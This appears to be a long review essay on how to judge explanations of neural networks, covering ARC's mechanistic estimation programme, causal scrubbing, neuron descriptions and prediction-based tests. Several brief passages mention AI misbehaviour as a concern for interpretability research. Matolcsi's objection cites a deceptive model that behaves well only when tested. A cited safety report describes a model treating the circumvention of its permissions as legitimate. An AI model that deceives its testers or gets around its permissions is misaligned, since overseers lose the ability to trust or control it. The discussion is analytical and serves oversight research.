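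The context stops an explanation from passing the test by stating the answer. Each context has its own average to estimate, and the explanation has to be ready before anyone draws *c*. A context of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, so no explanation of a realistic size could list all the averages. But if the context were only the first five bits of the ten-bit network, there would be 32 averages, which an explanation could list in about 160 bits.

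ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts, because accuracy on every context would be too strict a requirement. The context might encode an arbitrary computer program for the network to run, and the explanation can't contain information about a program that nobody has chosen yet.

The explanation may describe structures too complex for people to understand fully, because only the estimator has to use it. ARC limits the explanation's length partly because it wants to build the explanation alongside the network during training, which is practical only if updating the explanation takes about as much computation as updating the weights. ARC also thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" if an object's structure were much larger than the object itself. The Game of Life pattern that was longer than the rules isn't necessarily a counterexample, since the estimator may run for as long as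 sampling does and might find such patterns by itself.

ARC doesn't claim that a mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by much. Suppose the average depends on 1,024 cases that are effectively coin tosses, and there is time to check 512 of them. A mechanistic estimator would check 512 different cases and count each of the rest as one half, for an expected squared error of about 0.00012, compared with about 0.00049 for sampling. Both errors come from the same randomness, which no explanation can remove. ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

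### The undefined condition

Ordinary random sampling meets the first three conditions without any explanation. The principle is therefore substantial only because of the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

ARC's working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. A 2026 account of ARC's programme by one of its researchers illustrates this by estimating an average score for the numbers below 2^30. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and their scores add up to 40. A sampler would estimate the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start by presuming that the scores are evenly split and unrelated, which gives an average of 0. The 1,000 checks then change only what we know about those 1,000 numbers, so the estimate becomes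 40/2^30.

If the presumption is right, the mechanistic estimate is much better, since a total of 40 is about what 1,000 coin tosses would produce. The estimate would be very inaccurate if nearly all numbers had an even number of prime factors. ARC holds that there would then be a structural reason for the imbalance, and that someone could add it to the explanation.

The example also shows that a mechanistic method may choose at random which cases to check. ARC had earlier proposed a rough test, that a method is mechanistic if it doesn't use random sampling, but warned that the test wasn't entirely correct. The summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't yet, because one of its conditions relies on the term.

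### Ten weights and forty bits

The AlgZoo collection contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and keeps a few numbers, its hidden state, as a memory. At each step it computes

*h*_new = ReLU(*A* *h*_old + *b* *x*),

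where *x* is the number it has just read and *A* and *b* contain weights. After the last step, a third set of weights turns the hidden state into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).

The smallest network ARC discusses has two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC also built an ideal version by hand, which is easier to follow. Its first neuron ends up holding the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or 0 if it doesn't. Its second neuron holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or 0 if it doesn't. If the first neuron is active, the first number is smaller and gets the higher score. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after one step and 2 and 0 after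 two, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's, so that Δ should be positive when the first number is larger. Every possible input is a point in a plane, with *x*₀ and *x*₁ as its coordinates. The plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge

Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

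where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. In four of the wedges, it is enough to know which of the two is larger to see that Δ always has the right sign. The other two wedges contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the right answer changes. Here *a*₀ and *a*₁ have to be equal for the network to be perfect, and they agree to within about one part in 2^11, or 2,048.

The error rate follows from this mismatch. The network changes its answer along a line of slope *a*₀/*a*₁, which differs from 1 by about 2^−11. Near the diagonal, a difference in angle is about half the difference in slope, so the line is about 2^−12 radians off the diagonal. The network is wrong between the line and the diagonal on both sides of the origin, a total angle of about 2^−11 radians. Every direction is equally likely for two independent Gaussian numbers, so the error rate is this angle divided by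 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

This took only a handful of operations, whereas random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. The explanation is excellent when judged by its squared error for the amount of computation used.

For surprise accounting, ARC counts the facts it had to check. The signs of the ten weights take 10 bits, and whether the absolute value of each of the four weights in *A* is above or below 1 takes 4 more. Comparing *a*₀ with *a*₁ in the four outer wedges takes another 4. In each of the two middle wedges, an agreement to within one part in 2^11 takes 11 bits, or 22 for both. The total is 10 + 4 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is essentially exact.

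ARC could have left out the four bits for the outer wedges. Only one neuron is active in each of these wedges, so the ratio *a*₀/*a*₁ is the size of one of the weights in *A*. ARC had already checked whether these weights were larger or smaller than 1, which settles the comparisons and reduces the total to 36 bits. This makes little difference to ARC's conclusion. Training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle wedges almost equal, so about 40 bits is a plausible figure for the amount of optimization behind the network. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

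### Thirty-two weights

The next network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately already takes too much computation to count as an explanation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a deep enough network, the checks would contain far more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights, and training can't have put in more optimization than the weights can hold.

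ARC therefore used approximate symmetries in the network to handle several regions at once. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which use different amounts of computation, and found that it could roughly match sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

A single estimate might be close to the truth by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights to produce many slightly different networks with different accuracies, then averages the method's squared error over them. Training many networks from different random starts would be a better test, but it would take more compute.

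### Five neurons out of sixteen

The largest of the three has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understands five of its neurons fairly well. The values of two of them, neurons 2 and 4, add up to the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For the list 3, 5, 2, the two neurons' values are 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0, which add up to 3, 5 and 5.

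Neurons 1, 6 and 7 use this pair to compute other maxima, and each subtracts the latest number from its maximum. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of the whole list so far. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

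| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best estimate compared with sampling | Accuracy of the hand-built network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | Wrong 1 time in 13,000 | Far more efficient | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate | 99% |

ARC nevertheless counts its explanation of the 432-weight network as incomplete, mainly because nobody has turned this partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC says that even matching sampling here would be a major research breakthrough, and has posed it as a challenge to other researchers. Another reason is that most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections that are much harder to interpret. ARC also can't match most of the trained neurons to counterparts in the hand-built network, which has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. Finally,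 ARC described the five neurons only approximately and didn't work out how the errors add up.

The explanation is incomplete because most of the neurons are unexplained. It also falls short by the standard of description length, because most of the weights must still be listed one by one. The hand-built network shows how a network could do the task, but it doesn't explain how this one does.

But a critic doesn't have to accept ARC's main reason. Suppose someone found a simple, approximately correct formula for each of the 16 neurons, and the formulas together predicted nearly all the network's answers, including its mistakes. Most interpretability researchers would call that a very good explanation. ARC would still want someone to deduce the 95.3% from the formulas, which might be a hard mathematical problem even when everyone understands the mechanism. Running the network on 10,000 random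 lists gives the same number to within about 0.2 percentage points. Requiring a deduction makes sense for ARC's purpose, which is to estimate failures too rare to show up in samples, but it is less convincing as a definition of understanding.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's clearest successes are with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The task is to estimate each output's average over those inputs for one particular set of weights.

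The method, called cumulant propagation, relies on the fact that a sum of many small contributions nearly follows a bell curve. If the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, we can calculate its average output without running the network. It is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

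The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. It uses exact formulas for the weighted sums. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the function with a polynomial and drops the terms that matter least. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes longer but reduces the error.

For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*²/ε². ARC proved that its best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/*n*² and the nonlinear functions are polynomials. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute.

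ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations that sampling did. Its advantage was even larger for rare events. Sampling with N runs is essentially useless for estimating a probability well below 1/N, but with about the same number of operations the algorithm could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code. ARC also used the algorithm's estimates to train a small network, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

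ARC has found similar methods for some other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general method, which alternates between computing one step exactly and simplifying the result before it becomes too complex.

These results support the principle but don't test it as a standard for explanations, because the estimator receives no explanation. In the principle's terms, the random weights are the context and θ is empty. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants can become important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones to track. ARC expects this to be much more difficult.

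### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, and the lowest score wins. Shares below a set minimum count as that minimum. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. ARC said in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, although its own methods broke down as networks got deeper.

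The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks with 32 layers for the first main round. Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers therefore made the second round's networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive.

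ARC conjectures that the squared error of its method, divided by the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/*n*)^K, where L is the number of layers and K is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks. L/*n* fell from 1/8 in the first round to 1/64 in the second. If the conjecture is right, this change alone lowers the bound for a third-order method by a factor of 512.

Entrants' own reports are consistent with this, although they wrote them with help from language models and nobody seems to have checked them independently. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published entries, cites an entrant who found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold in networks with 4 layers to 1.3-fold in networks with 32. The survey covers only a small part of the field, because the entrants with the best scores published nothing. In the second round, 504aldo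 reported in *Everything we tried* that cumulant-based methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200.

504aldo's program, which was in about tenth place, shows how unclear the boundaries of "mechanistic" are. It contains a table of 16 numbers that 504aldo fitted to eight example networks and then used on new ones. The program never samples the network it is estimating, but it relies on new networks resembling those eight.

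Submissions for the second round close on 17 October 2026, so there is no final ranking yet. The first round showed that the known mechanistic methods weren't good enough for networks of that depth. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough estimator exists. A win for the known mechanistic methods in the second round would mostly confirm that they work for wide, fairly shallow networks, which ARC's theorem already suggested.

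### Compression as a way to state an explanation

Short descriptions may still have a role in ARC's programme, as a way to write the explanation down. ARC has outlined an approach that assumes we have an estimator that works for every set of weights with no efficient compression, meaning no much shorter program that quickly rebuilds them. For any other network, the explanation would be such a program, and we would apply the estimator to it instead of to the weights. This depends on the hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the weights compressible. ARC has since said that it doesn't think the approach works exactly as stated, because what needs compressing may be something the network computes from its weights rather than the weights themselves.

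The 2026 account of ARC's programme likewise calls certain types of compression the best current guess for how to communicate structure. But the shortest description is often useless. The network AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. A program containing these would be very short, but it would have to repeat the whole training to produce the weights. The account suggests that an explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. A description's length would then matter only together with its running time, as with the compact proofs for Max-of-K.

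ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. According to the account, this part of the programme is half-baked, and continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

### Matolcsi's objections

ARC has drawn attention to a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025. He doubts that anyone could find the explanations ARC needs, even if they exist.

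The matching sampling principle doesn't address this, since it is only a claim that an explanation exists. In ARC's second version, "train and explain", every training procedure should have an explaining procedure that runs alongside it, takes about as long and produces a good enough explanation. This is close to Christiano's earlier conjecture that finding an explanation is never harder than finding the model. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

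Matolcsi objects that the search needs some measure of what makes an explanation good, and that the wrong measure would waste all the available computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects them. Most standards would favor an explanation that derives both facts from gravity. A search guided by such a standard might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's laws, which the model never used, before it reached anything that matters for safety. Unification, which Kitcher thought essential to explanation, would therefore be a harmful goal for this search.

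ARC answers that an explanation only has to contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi says he never understood how to turn this into a procedure. The 2026 account moves towards one by proposing to record each new piece of structure when training adds it to the weights. It also gives a reason not to wait until training is over. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that always give the same outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, nobody could efficiently work out from the finished model which of two such programs it came from. But ARC has no working method for recording structure during training either, so the objection stands.

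Matolcsi worries most about regularities that a model picks up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually occur together in its training text. The reasons for that lie in American history, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept the association as a brute fact. But if an explanation may accept brute facts, it could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", which could be true of a deliberately deceptive model. Matolcsi sees no clear way to decide which brute facts to allow. The AlgZoo networks avoid the problem because their tasks are purely mathematical.

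One ARC researcher replied that a theory of explanations for neural networks would be valuable even before anyone solved this problem. After discussion, he agreed that no realistic safety application can avoid it, because the models that matter learn from real data. He still thought the problem would become more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

According to the 2026 account, sampling is acceptable for learning about the data but not for learning about the model. Training may have shaped the model to look good to us, but unless someone has tampered with the data, we have no similar reason to distrust the inputs. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and we want to know how often a network that outputs 1 for positive inputs will output 1. Counting the positive inputs among T samples gives an expected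 squared error of 0.25/T. If we use the samples only to estimate the mean, and then calculate the answer from the bell curve, the error is about 0.16/T.

This is a good answer to where the inputs come from, but it leaves open which of a model's own behaviours we may treat as brute facts when explaining it. Under surprise accounting, a table of memorised facts is acceptable if no other explanation has a lower total surprise, but for a large model nobody can check that there isn't a better explanation.

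Matolcsi puts the full programme's chance of success at about zero, and says that people at ARC usually put it at 10% to 20%. He says he would change his mind to some extent if a single method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. ARC worked out its explanations of the two smaller AlgZoo networks case by case, and both networks do the same task. Its general methods work without such analysis, but only for networks with random weights.

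## Explanations judged by how well they predict behaviour

ARC grades an explanation by how well it predicts one number, the network's average output. Most interpretability researchers instead check whether an explanation reproduces individual outputs, and whether it correctly predicts what happens when they change something inside the network. These tests are easier to run than ARC's, and some work on language models. But many different explanations of the same network can pass them.

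### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could try nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

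Some interpretability researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when they remove everything else, and then interpret its neurons. Others start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry it out. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on the same network.

The circuit search ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The next step was to try to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into low and high ranges, which can often be done in more than one way. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if only 0 counts as low, and an AND gate if 1 does too. The circuits had an average of about 536 readings that were consistent from layer to layer, for a total of 45,543.

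For the algorithm search, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two of them by hand. One is "A or B, but not both", which combines an OR gate and a NAND gate (the reverse of AND). The other is "A without B, or B without A". To test a formula, they used interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose certain neurons represent "A or B", which is false on the input 0, 0 and true on 1, 0. If we copy those neurons' activations from the run on 1, 0 into the run on 0, 0, the formula predicts that the network's output will change from 0 to 1, because "not both" is still true. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network does what the formula predicts. They found 159 ways to place the formulas in the network with 100% accuracy, including some for each formula.

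These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, and so does the same formula in two places. But the two formulas are different algorithms, and a perfect fit wasn't enough to choose between them.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This makes sense because XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation of XOR alone has few chances to be wrong. But a network trained on a richer task can still have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to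 tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

Choosing the shortest explanation would not have settled which one to accept. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. An explanation's length also depends on the code used to write it. If the basic gates are AND, OR, NAND and NOT, "A or B, but not both" takes three gates and the other formula takes five. If "A without B" is also a basic gate, both take three.

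They leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different basic entities and make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, or to pass several different kinds of test. (Attempts to prove bounds did separate two accounts of group multiplication that were both true of single neurons.)

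The practical answer seems right to me as long as the competing explanations give the same predictions for everything we will want to predict. But two explanations can give the same predictions for every output of the intact network and different predictions for an edited version, and editing is one of the main reasons people want explanations.

### Causal scrubbing

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers test one hypothesis at a time. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a systematic way to do this. A hypothesis must specify which parts of the network matter and what each part represents, and it then implies that many changes inside the network should not affect its behaviour.

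*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. If we claim that part of a network detects whether the input is even, we can replace its activation on one even input with its activation on another, and the output shouldn't change. If we claim that a part doesn't matter, we can replace its activation with one from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows at once, choosing the other inputs at random. Redwood Research prefers replacing activations this way to setting them to zero, because zero may be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives.

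The score compares three losses:

score = (*L*_shuffled − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_model).

*L*_model is the loss of the intact network, *L*_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and *L*_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled. A hypothesis scores 100% if the replacements leave the loss unchanged.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The basic claim was that three attention heads matter. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the other checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding details about how the first check works gave a score of 88%, adding details about the second instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The intact model's loss was 0.0003, so a score of 72% means the scrubbed model had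 about 28% of the loss it would have with shuffled answers.

The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements. Testing the full hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters, by contrast, allows no replacements, so it always scores 100% even though it explains nothing. Like the full table for the ten-bit network, it is perfectly accurate because it leaves nothing out. A causal scrubbing score is therefore informative only alongside some measure of how specific the hypothesis is, so the method still relies partly on simplicity.

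The second test concerned induction, where a language model continues a repeated phrase. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the model predicts "Lovelace". In researchers' simple account of this, one attention head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head finds the word that followed the earlier "Ada". This account scored only 35% in a two-layer model. Redwood Research lengthened the account and raised its score to 86% by letting the later head match three tokens in a row, letting more information through from the first layer and treating three heads in that layer as special cases.

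It isn't clear how good 86% is. A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented on the post that he no longer thought he knew how to interpret such numbers. Scores that low might mean that an explanation is right apart from minor factors, or that it's too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging explanations by whether people can use them, for example to construct inputs that fool the model or to tell apart two mechanisms behind the same behaviour. In a later comment, a member of the team called the metric the most reasonable one available, but said the results had helped convince the team to give up interpretability. Another commenter had better results with a toy network for modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up quite well.

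Causal scrubbing can also accept false hypotheses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks it as the most permissive of three formal tests. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. It may also miss a mechanism that suppresses a heuristic in cases where the heuristic fails. On inputs where the heuristic works, this mechanism only hurts performance. If the test uses only those inputs and the hypothesis omits the mechanism, scrubbing it away can improve performance and offset the hypothesis's other omissions. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether its score collapses.

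### Circuits and stand-in models in language models

Circuits found in language models are usually incomplete too. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour worse, and sufficient if the model still shows the behaviour when activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from a different input. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient together, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

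Circuit tracing uses a simplified stand-in for the model. For example, researchers can replace every MLP with a transcoder, whose features are easier to label than neurons, and then trace how the features affect one another. This is useful only if the stand-in behaves like the original, and how closely it does so depends heavily on the test. In the comparison by Bushnaq and colleagues, when each transcoder received the original model's activations, the best transcoders gave the right next token about 16% less probability than the original did (geometric average). When their inputs included the errors of earlier transcoders, they gave it between 18 and 33 times less.

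The second test better measures whether a stand-in can predict behaviour by itself, because the stand-in's activations aren't corrected at each layer. A chain of features can therefore look accurate when each layer is checked separately but still predict badly as a whole.

### Predicting a neuron's activity from a description

Explanations in ordinary language are harder to test by replacing activations, because it isn't clear which replacements a sentence allows. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), from the OpenAI project whose labels Gross found hard to trust, used simulation scoring instead. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then predicted from the description alone how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

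Most scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average of 0.15, with only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scoring above 0.8. Descriptions by humans also scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions tended to name a general category when the neuron responded to something narrower.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a random sample of 300 from the best descriptions, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything it describes and on nothing else. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description. The descriptions covered only half of the phrases on which the neurons were active. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday",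 and also to "class".

Higher simulation scores didn't go with greater accuracy on this test. The correlation across the 300 descriptions was −0.1, though all 300 had high scores, which makes a strong correlation less likely. Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate description can score well. Bills et al. calculated each score from ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the description says "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.5%. The description will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about half of what it covers. Huang and colleagues detect the error by choosing texts that contain "2001".

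They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. A neuron can respond to years without affecting the model's output about them. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should output "2024". If the model uses a group of neurons to identify the year in the prompt, replacing their activations with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

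Huang and colleagues ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions changed the model's answers about as often as choosing them at random. Descriptions of number neurons did somewhat better. Choosing the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with the relevant words was much simpler and worked far better on all tasks. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer on any task. The descriptions therefore helped predict the neurons' activity but were almost no help in predicting the effects of interventions.

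Vague wording is part of the problem. The description "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Such descriptions are short partly because they leave the reader to decide what they cover. Counting their letters therefore understates their description length, since two readers can make the same predictions only if they also share the missing details. Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language.

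### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

A more recent paper, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), tests predictions about behaviour instead of neurons. It judges explanations by whether they help someone predict what a language model will do when the prompt changes.

One of their examples is a mistake by Google's Gemma-3-27B. A user asks it to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose inputs are named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 cases, the response states that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it really returns numbers from 2 to 11. One explanation is that the input names cause the mistake. This predicts that neutral names should eliminate it, and when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.

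Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. A language model searches another model's responses for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompts in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars. The results supply test questions about whether a particular edit has a large effect. A claim that it does counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

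The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help with these questions. A predictor, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would have a large effect. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes an activation in words) or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The score is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

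| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, and more tool calls made no difference.

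The tools did influence the predictors. In one case, the target model had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel, so it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder kept describing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else and got the answer right. In other cases, the tool revealed something useful, such as an association that the model had memorised. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

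Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they explicitly identified the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. The predictor could already see the behaviour and that part of the prompt in the conversation.

This is strong evidence against using these three tools to explain ordinary behaviour, but not against interpretability in general. The tools only read activations, and an account of the circuits or weights might supply what they miss. Karvonen and colleagues also had to forbid interventions, since a predictor who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Similar tools have helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to hide something, probably because the hidden topic showed up in the activations but not in the conversation.

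An explanation's predictive value also depends on who reads it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in ordinary language. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Training models to answer yes or no about the effect of an edit worked better, and their answers were about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4.8. But a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did, so the researchers found no sign that models used special access to their own workings.

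Anthropic also uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues discuss one claim from these reports, that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it regarded this as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a case nobody has tested. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, but still consider the tools valuable as evidence about internal states.

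### Prediction without understanding

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 without looking inside the target model. It had no account of the target's mechanisms and presumably relied on its general knowledge of how people write and how language models respond. Good predictions are therefore not enough to show that someone understands a mechanism.

Philosophers of science have made a more general version of this objection. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that better prediction in brain research no longer brings better understanding. For nearly three decades, researchers used a simple model to work out intended movements from activity in the motor cortex. It assumes that each neuron fires more the closer the intended movement is to that neuron's preferred direction, and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Researchers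 now think both assumptions are false, but the model is easy to understand and worked surprisingly well, partly because the brain compensates for some of its errors when a person uses it to control a device. Newer methods, including artificial neural networks, predict much better, but scientists learn less from them about how the brain works.

Chirimuuta draws on the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who imagine an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly but gives no reasons. They wouldn't call this oracle a scientific theory. On their view, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise in broad terms what it implies without doing exact calculations.

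A copy of a neural network predicts everything the network will do, which is an objection to judging explanations by prediction alone. The usual reply is that the purpose of understanding is to predict what happens on new inputs and after interventions, but the copy predicts both perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by this purpose, and the neuroscientist Garrett Stanley similarly regards successful decoding as the test of whether we understand the neural code.

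Predictive power also depends on how much computation the predictions take. This excludes the copy, which takes as much computation as the network itself, because a good explanation has to take less. De Regt's requirement is then quite close to a predictive standard, because recognising consequences without exact calculation is a way of predicting with little computation. The main remaining disagreement is whether a person has to be able to make the predictions. Chirimuuta is concerned with what human experts can grasp, while ARC would accept an explanation that only an algorithm can use.

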